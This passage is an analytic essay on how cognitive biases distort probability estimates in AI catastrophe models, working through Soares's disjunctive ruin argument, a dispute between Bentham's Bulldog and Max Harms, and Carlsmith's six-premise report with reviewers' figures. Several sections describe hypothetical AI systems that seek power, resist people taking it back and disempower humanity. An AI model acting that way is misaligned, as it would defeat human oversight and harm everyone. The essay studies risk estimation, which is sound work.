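A threat model usually details how an attack could succeed but not the ways it could fail. Brenner and Koehler, in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, note that people judging one of several possibilities evaluate all the alternatives together as a single leftover hypothesis. Support theory implies that this grouping reduces support for the alternatives and raises the judged probability of the named possibility. An expert is in this position when they read three pages on how an AI-assisted attack succeeds and must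 weigh them against the words "does not succeed".

### A pull towards equal shares

The number of items on a list also affects the probabilities people assign, even if none of the items brings any evidence to mind. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among whatever events the analyst has listed. They suggest that people typically start by giving each event the same probability and then adjust too little.

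*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability judgement as a weighted average of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence alone would put biological attacks at 5 per cent of the catastrophic risk from AI, and that an expert gives the evidence a weight of 0.7 and the equal split 0.3. If the form lists only "biological attack" and "everything else", the expert's answer is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 18.5 per cent. If the form lists ten categories, the answer is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 6.5 per cent.

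The modeller can shift the result without meaning to. Someone who knows a lot about misuse may divide it into cyberattacks, biological attacks, chemical attacks and fraud, and leave loss of control as a single item. Splitting the risk equally among these five items gives misuse 80 per cent before anyone has considered the evidence, compared with 50 per cent if misuse were also a single item.

This also casts doubt on whether the small increase in "Other" in the car experiment came from students thinking of missing causes such as the ignition. If probability were split equally, each branch would get 14 per cent in the full tree, which has seven branches, and 25 per cent in a short tree, which has four. "Other" could therefore have grown a little simply because the list was shorter.

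Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the lower and upper probabilities given by untrained people depended on the list in the same way. The form of the question also matters. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* discusses the example of judging whether next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, "hotter" and "not hotter", starts from one half, while someone who thinks of seven days starts from one seventh. Many risk models ask a separate yes-or-no question about each threat, which invites a starting point of one half for each one.

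### Long lists of unlikely events

In studies by Slovic and colleagues, participants judged 41 causes of death one at a time. They generally overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. The nine rarest, which included botulism, fireworks and poisoning by vitamins, killed about 100 people a year in the United States, but the participants' estimates for those nine add up to more than 1,200.

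The researchers had told these participants that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, which may have pushed the small estimates up. But experts on AI risk also have reference points, and few would enter a probability as small as one in a million on a form. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one is about 5 per cent. If the experts enter 2 per cent for each route because they won't go lower, the model gives about 18 per cent.

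A modeller who leaves out routes to catastrophe underestimates the total probability, while one who lists many routes and has experts judge each separately may overestimate it. Overlap between the routes adds to the overestimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible and observed risks, contains many overlapping entries, so anyone who added up a probability for each would count some catastrophes twice.

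### Is ruin the default?

A well-known argument that AI is likely to lead to ruin depends on the number of routes to that outcome. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks there is a more than 90 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to ruin within our lifetimes. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Soares (2022) wrote *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* in response to readers who thought such a high figure must depend on one particular story coming true. He argues that the great majority of possible futures with AGI end in ruin, and that humanity can escape only by keeping to a narrow course.

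"Disjunctive" means joined by OR. Several things must go right, and the failure of any one is enough for ruin. Someone must have a way to deploy AGI that prevents the world's destruction, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment (making the system pursue the aims its developers intend), and the organisation in charge must be able to handle the system safely. Soares leaves unforeseen misuse out of the estimate, and it would be another route to ruin.

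If A, B and C stand for the three successes, the argument is:

P(ruin) = 1 − P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

If each of the three factors has a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of ruin is 87.5 per cent, and it falls to about 27 per cent if each has a 0.9 chance. If the three chances are equal, each must be below about 0.46 for the chance of ruin to exceed 90 per cent. The OR structure makes ruin more likely, but most of the pessimism comes from the low chances of success.

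Critics answer that this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. The usual version makes an event look improbable by listing many steps and giving each a middling probability, whereas this one lists many ways the event could happen and gives each slightly too high a probability. An author usually calls the case disjunctive without writing down any numbers, and readers supply the overestimates themselves. The formula above shows how close the two versions are, since its last term is a chain of steps to survival, and anyone can lower the estimated probability of survival by adding steps.

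The charge succeeds only if the individual probabilities are too high, and the form of the argument doesn't show that they are. Soares's critics need to say which condition is likelier to hold than he thinks, or why humanity could survive without it. The second reply is more promising because a list of necessary conditions tends to hide alternatives. For instance, if only a few developers could build AGI and all of them were cautious, nobody would need a plan for restraining reckless ones. Support theory suggests that it would be fairer to describe the ways things could go well in as much detail as the ways they could go badly, and then ask for the probabilities again.

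MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses a similar argument for a narrower claim, that an AI system able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people. It lists several advantages, each enough on its own, including speed, mathematical ability and the option of running software on more computers. The chance that at least one is enough depends on how independent they are. If there are six independent advantages, each with a 30 per cent chance of being enough, that chance is 88 per cent. But they may share an obstacle, such as experiments that take months however fast the experimenter thinks. If that obstacle would defeat either all six or none, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

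### When the total is only a minimum

Most quantitative models of AI risk cover far fewer routes than Soares has in mind. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on concluded that a model may systematically underestimate total risk if its scenarios capture only a fraction of the possible ones, and that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. They knew of no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, where catalogues of attacks exist, and loss of control has no past cases from which to build a catalogue.

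A lower bound can show that a risk is too high. If the law limits expected damage to $600 million a year and the modelled scenarios alone come to $700 million, the risk exceeds the limit regardless of what the unmodelled scenarios add. But if the modelled scenarios come to $400 million, showing that the risk is within the limit also requires showing that the unmodelled scenarios add no more than $200 million.

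The most natural way to show this is to ask experts what share of the total risk the scenarios cover, but this is the question the students got wrong. Students who saw only the battery, fuel and engine branches thought these covered 86 per cent of failures, while those who saw the full tree gave the same branches 53 per cent. With the model's scenarios unchanged, dividing $400 million by 0.86 gives about $465 million, which is under the limit, while dividing it by 0.53 gives about $755 million, which is over.

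Jackson and colleagues say that lower bounds can help to identify the main routes to harm and to compare precautions, whereas enforcing a threshold may need cautious assumptions and an upper bound. A comparison can still be wrong if the missing scenarios favour one option. SaferAI's nine scenarios all concern cybercrime, so a comparison based on them would omit the benefit of a precaution that also made biological attacks harder.

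The term "lower bound" is also accurate only if the modelled scenarios don't overlap and nobody has overestimated them. SaferAI's estimates rest on detailed descriptions of each attack, and support theory gives some reason to expect that such detail leads to high estimates. A figure of $400 million could therefore be too high for the nine scenarios and too low for AI-assisted crime as a whole, so a regulator couldn't safely treat it as either a minimum or a maximum.

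A more systematic search would at least reduce the number of missing branches. Jackson and colleagues describe how *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* starts from a classification of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect, instead of from familiar attacks. Assessors work forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the system. This could reveal a route that no existing narrative describes. The method doesn't provide a probability for the routes that the search still misses, and a regulator who wants an upper bound needs one.

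## Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps

Even when a tree has no missing branches, someone must combine its probabilities to get an overall figure, which along a single path means multiplying them. In the hospital tree, 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 gave a 3 per cent chance of lost records. Writers on AI risk disagree sharply about multiplying longer chains of probabilities. Some see it as a trick that can make any danger look negligible, while others see it as a safeguard against believing a story because it is persuasive.

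The rule behind the calculation isn't in dispute. It is the three-stage rule from SaferAI's models extended to n steps, and its name is the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × P(A₃|A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ|A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Counting cases shows why multiplying the rates works. Imagine 1,000 emails like the gang's. Staff open 200 of them, the software escapes detection in 100 of those, and the backups fail in 30 of those 100. Multiplying the three rates, 200/1,000 × 100/200 × 30/100, gives 30/1,000. The 200s and the 100s cancel because each rate applies only to the cases that got through every earlier step. The rule holds for any number of steps, and the steps don't have to be independent.

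The calculation can go wrong when an analyst uses P(A₃), the chance of the third step considered alone, where the rule has P(A₃|A₁ and A₂), the chance of the third step given that the first two happen. The two are equal if the steps are independent. If they aren't, the separate chances only loosely limit the chance that all the steps happen. Suppose five steps each have a 50 per cent chance. The chance that all five happen is zero if two of them can't both happen, and 50 per cent if all five always happen or fail together.

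### Five steps with one hidden cause

Suppose an attack on a hospital has five steps, and the hospital's defences are either neglected or well kept. The analyst doesn't know which, and thinks the two are equally likely. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 against neglected defences and 0.1 against well-kept ones. The steps are independent given the state of the defences.

Considered alone, every step has a chance of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. An analyst who multiplies these figures gets 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent. The true chance that all five succeed is:

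0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

That is 29.5 per cent, more than nine times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst works out the right conditional probabilities. Before the attack, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the defences are neglected. If the first step succeeds, that chance rises to 0.45/0.5, or 90 per cent, so the second step has a probability of success of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each further success makes her more confident that the defences are neglected.

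| Step | Chance of neglected defences, after the earlier successes | Chance that this step succeeds | Chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 36.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.90 | 32.8% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 0.90 | 29.5% |

Almost all the uncertainty is in the first step, because the other four mostly test the same thing again. SaferAI's models use a shortcut, conditioning each step only on the one before it. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.82⁴, or about 23 per cent, which is much closer but still too low.

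Dependence between steps can also make the simple product too high, when one step makes another less likely. For example, a story about AI might require a developer to be careless enough to release a dangerous system and then careful enough to hide every sign of it. In most threat narratives, though, the steps share causes that make them all more likely, such as a very capable system or a complacent government, so the product is usually too low.

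### Six coin tosses for Donald Trump

The best-known example comes from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver and his team compared Trump to earlier candidates whose campaigns had failed, such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann (Morris, 2016). Silver based the figure on six "stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive, including heightened scrutiny as voters started to weigh candidates' strengths and weaknesses, and an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop him. According to Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5⁶ is 0.0156, or about 2 per cent.

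Trump won the nomination, but that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance do happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a better test in 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the remaining two, and so a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair to Silver, because traders knew how easily Trump had passed the first four stages, whereas a forecaster in August 2015 had to average over narrow and clear wins. But that difference seems unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

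A reader could have found a fault in the method before anyone voted. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that all 17 candidates had to win attention, withstand scrutiny, do well in the early states and collect delegates. If each had a 50 per cent chance at each of six stages, their chances of nomination would add up to about 27 per cent, although one of them was almost certain to be nominated. Silver could have answered that the other candidates had better odds at some stages, but Trump was leading in the polls. This check is rarely possible for models of AI catastrophe, because they usually estimate the chance of one outcome, not of several rival outcomes whose chances must add up to 100 per cent.

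Yudkowsky gave the multiple-stage fallacy its name, with Silver's forecast as an example, and traced it to three mistakes.

One mistake is to multiply probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he seemed in August 2015, not as he would seem after a run of victories. Knowing the chain rule only partly protects against this, because people who imagine a surprise revise their beliefs less than people who live through one. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments with a similar result. Supposing that an event had happened appeared to change people's other beliefs less than learning that it had. The effect on a long product can be large. In the hospital example, an analyst who moves each estimate only half as far from 0.5 as she should will get 11 per cent instead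 of 29.5.

Another mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky didn't think this had affected Silver's forecast much, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

The last is a preference for middling numbers. Trump's two remaining stages needed probabilities of about 90 and 80 per cent to match the markets' 74 per cent. Anyone who gave such figures without a market to point to would have sounded overconfident, and Yudkowsky thought that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are the most likely to avoid them. The table shows the highest final probability someone can reach if they never go above a certain probability for any step.

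| Highest figure given to any step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |

If an event has a 90 per cent chance and an analyst splits it into ten equally likely steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 0.99. A cautious person who writes 0.9 ten times will conclude that the event probably won't happen. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low total will be tempted to list more stages. Listing more stages lowers the total only if someone misjudges their probabilities. Splitting a step with probability 0.81 into two steps of 0.9 each leaves the product unchanged.

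According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver later wrote that he had "acted like a pundit" and suggested that he should have started from a chance of 10 to 12 per cent. If six stages have equal probabilities, each must be about 69 per cent to give a total of 11 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether a stage such as "survives heightened scrutiny" deserved 50 or 69 per cent, yet using 69 instead of 50 for all six stages makes the total about seven times as large.

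### In defence of stages

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), goes through the charges one by one.

His figures had been conditional from the start, as a footnote explained. His estimate of the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business, for instance, assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. He had also tried to account for how success at one step changed the odds of later ones. If technology could simulate his brain, computers would very likely be cheap, so he thought it unlikely that the simulation would cost too much to run. He saw simulation as the only serious route to revival,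 because he gave thawing and repairing the actual body less than a 0.1 per cent chance. He denied looking for a low number. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before doing the calculation how high the answer would have to be for him to sign up.

He partly conceded the point about middling numbers. An early version had so many categories of "other" failures that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, and he had since cut them back.

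A comment under Yudkowsky's post shows why people may condition their estimates poorly even when the question is conditional. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 per cent chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, something would probably have caused it. For example, cryonics might have grown into a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody developed the technology for revival. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and adjust about 30 estimates for each. He accepts that this is very hard, and calls it a reason to take predictions made this way less seriously.

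He nevertheless thinks the approach is generally good, and his main evidence is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people will complete a series of steps. Suppose that of 1,000 visitors to an online shop, 100 put something in the basket and 40 of those pay. The shop multiplies 0.1 by 0.4 and expects 4 per cent of future visitors to buy. Kaufman reports that such estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate. But the shop measured the 0.4 among people who had already filled a basket, so it had a conditional probability without anyone having to imagine that the first step had happened. Nobody has a count of frozen patients who reached the last stage, or of civilisations that built a dangerous AI. The success of funnels therefore supports the chain rule, which was never in doubt, but is little evidence that the method works with guessed probabilities.

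Kaufman also objected to calling the method a fallacy on the basis of two examples. Another comment under Yudkowsky's post asked whether the name referred to breaking an event into stages or to making particular mistakes while doing so. This ambiguity has led some people in later arguments to dismiss a product of probabilities simply for having several factors. Others have had to reply, rightly it seems, that the chain rule is true, and that an objector must show either that a stage was optional or that someone conditioned a probability incorrectly.

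### When the whole story seems too likely

People who judge a story as a whole, without dividing it up, tend to make the opposite error. The conjunction rule says that two things can't both be true more often than one of them is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

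The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore reworded it as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked people to choose a statement to bet on for a hypothetical $10, 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics reduced the error, but 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it on a similar test.

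The experiment closest to AI risk took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. No participant gave contradictory estimates, because each saw only one version. A reader of a single threat narrative likewise has no plainer version to compare it with.

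Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. For some, the list included the finding that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". On average, they ranked this as more likely than other students ranked the killing with no motive given. The motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence, so adding it can only lower the probability. Likewise, the story of the gang that turned to hospitals because it had failed against banks sounds more believable than "a gang attacks a hospital" but is less probable.

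Tversky and Kahneman think detail persuades because people answer an easier question instead of the one they were asked. With Linda, people judge how well a description fits her. With a cause and its effect, they find it natural to judge how likely the effect would be *if* the cause occurred, and this higher figure raises their estimate of the two happening together. An invasion of Poland would very plausibly have led to a break in relations, so people overlook how unlikely the invasion was. Another experiment supports this account. Of students who compared "Mr F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58 per cent called the longer statement more probable. When the researchers removed the link by giving the age to an unrelated Mr G., only 29 per cent did.

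People also misjudge the probabilities of combined events when no story is involved. In Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the subjective probability of compound events*, participants chose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on several such events combined. They behaved as if the probability of the combination were closer to the probabilities of its parts than it is. A plan with seven independent steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, has a 48 per cent chance of succeeding, but the high chance for each step leads people to overestimate it. The bias reverses when any one event is enough to produce the outcome. If seven independent safeguards each have a 0.1 chance of failing, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one fails, and people guess too low because each failure seems unlikely.

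People make fewer errors when the question is broken up. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for men who met both conditions. When the researchers asked beforehand what percentage were over 55, the share making this error fell to 31 per cent. Asking for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages lowered it to 25 per cent, and doing both lowered it to 11 per cent.

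An analyst who multiplies can't commit the conjunction fallacy, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than any of them. That keeps her estimates consistent, but the total can still be far too low. The same person can overestimate a story's probability when she reads it and underestimate it when she multiplies. Suppose the story has five steps, each with a true conditional probability of 0.9, so that the whole has a 59 per cent chance. If she reads it and finds every step convincing, she may think it 80 per cent likely. If she then estimates each step separately and never goes above 0.8, her total will be 33 per cent at most.

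It is less clear how often real forecasts suffer from the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce it, choosing details that fit the character or explained the event, and they say that their results don't show how common it is. A threat narrative written to persuade has similar details, but a dull or implausible detail could make readers more doubtful.

### A 2.6 per cent chance of doom

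Both errors appear in a recent dispute. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and named five points at which the catastrophe might be avoided. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, published a long rebuttal in 2026 that lists the five probabilities.

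| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligent agent | 10% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training with human feedback makes it safe | 70% | 0.3 |
| Other alignment methods succeed where that failed | 70% | 0.3 |
| AI systems cause a scare, and governments shut them down | 60% | 0.4 |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 |

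The catastrophe happens only if all five fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog considers even this an insane risk to run, but it is far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. In the passage Harms quotes, he agrees that enough stages and enough false modesty can make almost anything look improbable, but adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He says his own figures are "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He also distinguishes his case from Silver's forecast, arguing that a Trump who had survived three stages would probably survive the rest, whereas a world with a misaligned AI and no early scare could still easily escape disaster.

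Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, and that Bentham's Bulldog avoids the most obvious form of the error. But calling a number conditional doesn't make it conditional, so Harms examines the reasons behind the numbers. The case for the other alignment methods includes steering the AI's drives by reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. By that point in the chain, ordinary training of this kind has already failed, so counting it again makes the probability assigned to the third way out too high.

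The hidden-cause calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment has a 75 per cent chance of being easy and is otherwise hard. Ordinary training and the other methods each work with probability 0.9 if it is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. Considered alone, each has a 70 per cent chance of working. But if ordinary training fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 25 to 75 per cent, and the chance that the other methods work falls from 70 to 30 per cent. Putting 30 per cent in the third row raises the final figure from 2.6 to 6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog may have meant 70 per cent as the chance *after* ordinary training fails. If so, and if the two share a cause like this, he should have given the other methods more than 70 per cent before assuming that failure. Asking him for both figures would show whether he had updated on it.

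Harms also suggests merging the two alignment rows as a check. Since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, Bentham's Bulldog is committed to a 91 per cent chance that some alignment method works. The merger doesn't change the product, but 91 per cent is a bolder claim than two separate estimates of 70 per cent. If he had been asked about both together and answered 75 per cent, the final figure would be 7.2 per cent.

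The objection about middling numbers concerns the review's remark that, taking "the outside view on each step", there is considerable uncertainty about many of them. An outside view judges a case by what usually happens in similar cases and ignores its details. Harms replies with a chain of 100 years, in each of which humanity must survive superintelligence. Someone who knows nothing in particular about the year 2093 might think 99 per cent a modest enough estimate of the chance of surviving it. Using 99 per cent for every year gives a 37 per cent chance of surviving all 100, and so a 63 per cent chance of extinction. Here the habit of choosing middling numbers makes extinction look *more* likely. Someone who believed the risk over the century was 5 per cent would have to enter about 99.95 per cent for each year, and a general wish to be modest gives no reason to choose that figure over 99.

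Harms is less careful about the fourth row. For a shutdown to save humanity, Harms writes, an AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then keep the technology banned more or less for good. Harms quotes Bentham's Bulldog's observation that five steps at 80 per cent each come to about one in three, and calls the latter's 60 per cent "insanely overconfident". But Harms objects elsewhere to multiplying steps in this way. An incident terrible enough to frighten everybody would be easy to notice and would make both an alliance and a lasting ban more likely, so the five steps depend on each other and one in three is probably too low. Some of Harms's other doubts about this row are stronger, such as the suggestion that governments might respond to a scare by taking over the research and racing each other.

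The objections about weak updating, double counting and middling figures all concern the numbers that Bentham's Bulldog multiplied, so he could accept all three and keep his formula.

The objection about other routes affects the formula. Harms mentions people who use an obedient superintelligence for terrible ends, a gradual loss of human control without any takeover, and a single rogue system in a world where most are safe. Bentham's Bulldog had already given misuse a separate 8 per cent. The rogue system is harder to accommodate, because it could cause a catastrophe even if the second way out had worked. By his figures, 63 per cent of all futures end safely in that row. If 5 per cent of those went wrong, the risk would rise by 3.2 percentage points, which is more than the entire original estimate. The product would still be correct for a narrower event than "AI kills or disempowers everyone",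 but he would have to add a second term to cover the broader one.

| Change to the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog's own figures | 2.6% |
| Other alignment methods work 30% of the time, not 70% | 6.0% |
| A shutdown works one time in three, not 60% of the time | 4.3% |
| 5% of futures made safe by ordinary training go wrong anyway | 5.7% |
| All three changes | 13% |

None of these changes is extreme, but together they make the risk five times as high. If somebody were certain to build a superintelligence, the first factor would rise only from 0.9 to 1, and the total to 2.9 per cent. Each alignment factor, by contrast, could more than triple the total. Bentham's Bulldog and Harms could therefore agree completely about whether anyone will build such a system and whether it could win a conflict, and still give very different estimates of the risk.

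Harms would replace the five stages with two questions: whether anyone builds a superintelligence, which a scare might prevent, and whether it turns out fine if someone does. With fewer stages, fewer middling probabilities are multiplied together, but it is harder to see where the two writers disagree. If a shutdown counts as not building it, the five figures convert to an 85 per cent chance that a superintelligence is built and not shut down, and a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe in that case. Harms considers any estimate under 5 per cent, given that someone builds a superintelligence, overconfident or uninformed. A reader who finds each of the five figures reasonable but thinks 3 per cent is absurdly low has to change at least one of them or name a route to catastrophe that the five stages leave out.

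## One argument about power-seeking AI under different estimates

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) came before Bentham's Bulldog's five-stage argument, and many more people have put their own estimates into it. It divides the case for worrying about misaligned AI into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk. Twelve reviewers and a panel of forecasters then gave their own probabilities, most of them for the same six premises. Their answers show how much the result can change when the structure stays fixed and only the inputs differ.

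The story behind the premises is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so such a system with the wrong objectives has a reason to seek power and to resist anyone who tries to take it back. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread.

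| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
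| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could still have. Carlsmith rounded the product to 5 per cent and thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises.

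In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had reconsidered. Doubling the probability of the fifth premise to 80 per cent would have been enough by itself. All the estimates of this argument discussed here date from 2021 to 2023, and the people who made them may think differently now. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

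### What the premises keep and what they fix

The hospital tree left out the gang's motive. Carlsmith's premises keep the AI systems' motive, because the description of the systems includes their reason for seeking power. The premises also keep the order of events, but they fix three things that a storyteller could leave open.

Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He says that a later date would raise the figures. The date also affects the premises that don't seem to be about timing. A reader in late 2026 who considers the first premise certain might replace 65 per cent with 100, which raises the total to 7.9 per cent. But Carlsmith's other five figures cover systems that arrive at any time up to 2070. If the systems arrive early, researchers will have had less time to learn how to control them,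 and the third premise may need a higher figure too.

The damage threshold of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, separates failures that people could still correct from a complete loss of control. This distinction makes sense if failures grow gradually. If the first serious failure is likely to be a complete loss of control, premises 4 and 5 describe nearly the same event.

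The premises also cover only one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power, and misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. One anonymous reviewer objected that misuse and misalignment are correlated and that treating them separately hides this.

Other parts of the story are in the text but have no premise of their own. Carlsmith discusses "warning shots", smaller failures that might frighten people into acting, which affect both the fourth and fifth premises. Neel Nanda, one of the reviewers, wanted a separate premise for them. Without one, a reviewer who expects governments to respond well can lower the fourth figure, the fifth or both, and readers can't tell from the numbers whether she has counted the same response twice.

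### Carlsmith's own doubts

Carlsmith warned that his estimate might suffer from all three mistakes that Yudkowsky describes in the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepted that one applied, because the catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. The product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound even for the one route he considers. He added that an argument with very few premises can have the opposite fault of hiding how many separate things must happen.

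As a check, he reduced the six premises to three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak support for the original figure, because he knew his earlier answer and had tried to make the two versions consistent. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias.

He was also unsure of the inputs. When he entered low and high figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He worried that the people he talked to most about these questions were "heavily selected for being concerned about them".

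He also restated the argument in positive terms, which gave a 95 per cent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The wording matters because a 5 per cent chance of doom sounds like a cautious estimate, while the equivalent 95 per cent chance of safety sounds bold. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, an online post of the text, objected that the estimate implies about 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was far too high.

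### Where the reviewers disagreed

The reviewers included philosophers and AI safety researchers. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, later helped write *AI 2027*. The table omits an anonymous reviewer who skipped the third premise and whose overall estimate was below 0.001 per cent.

| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
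|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
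| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
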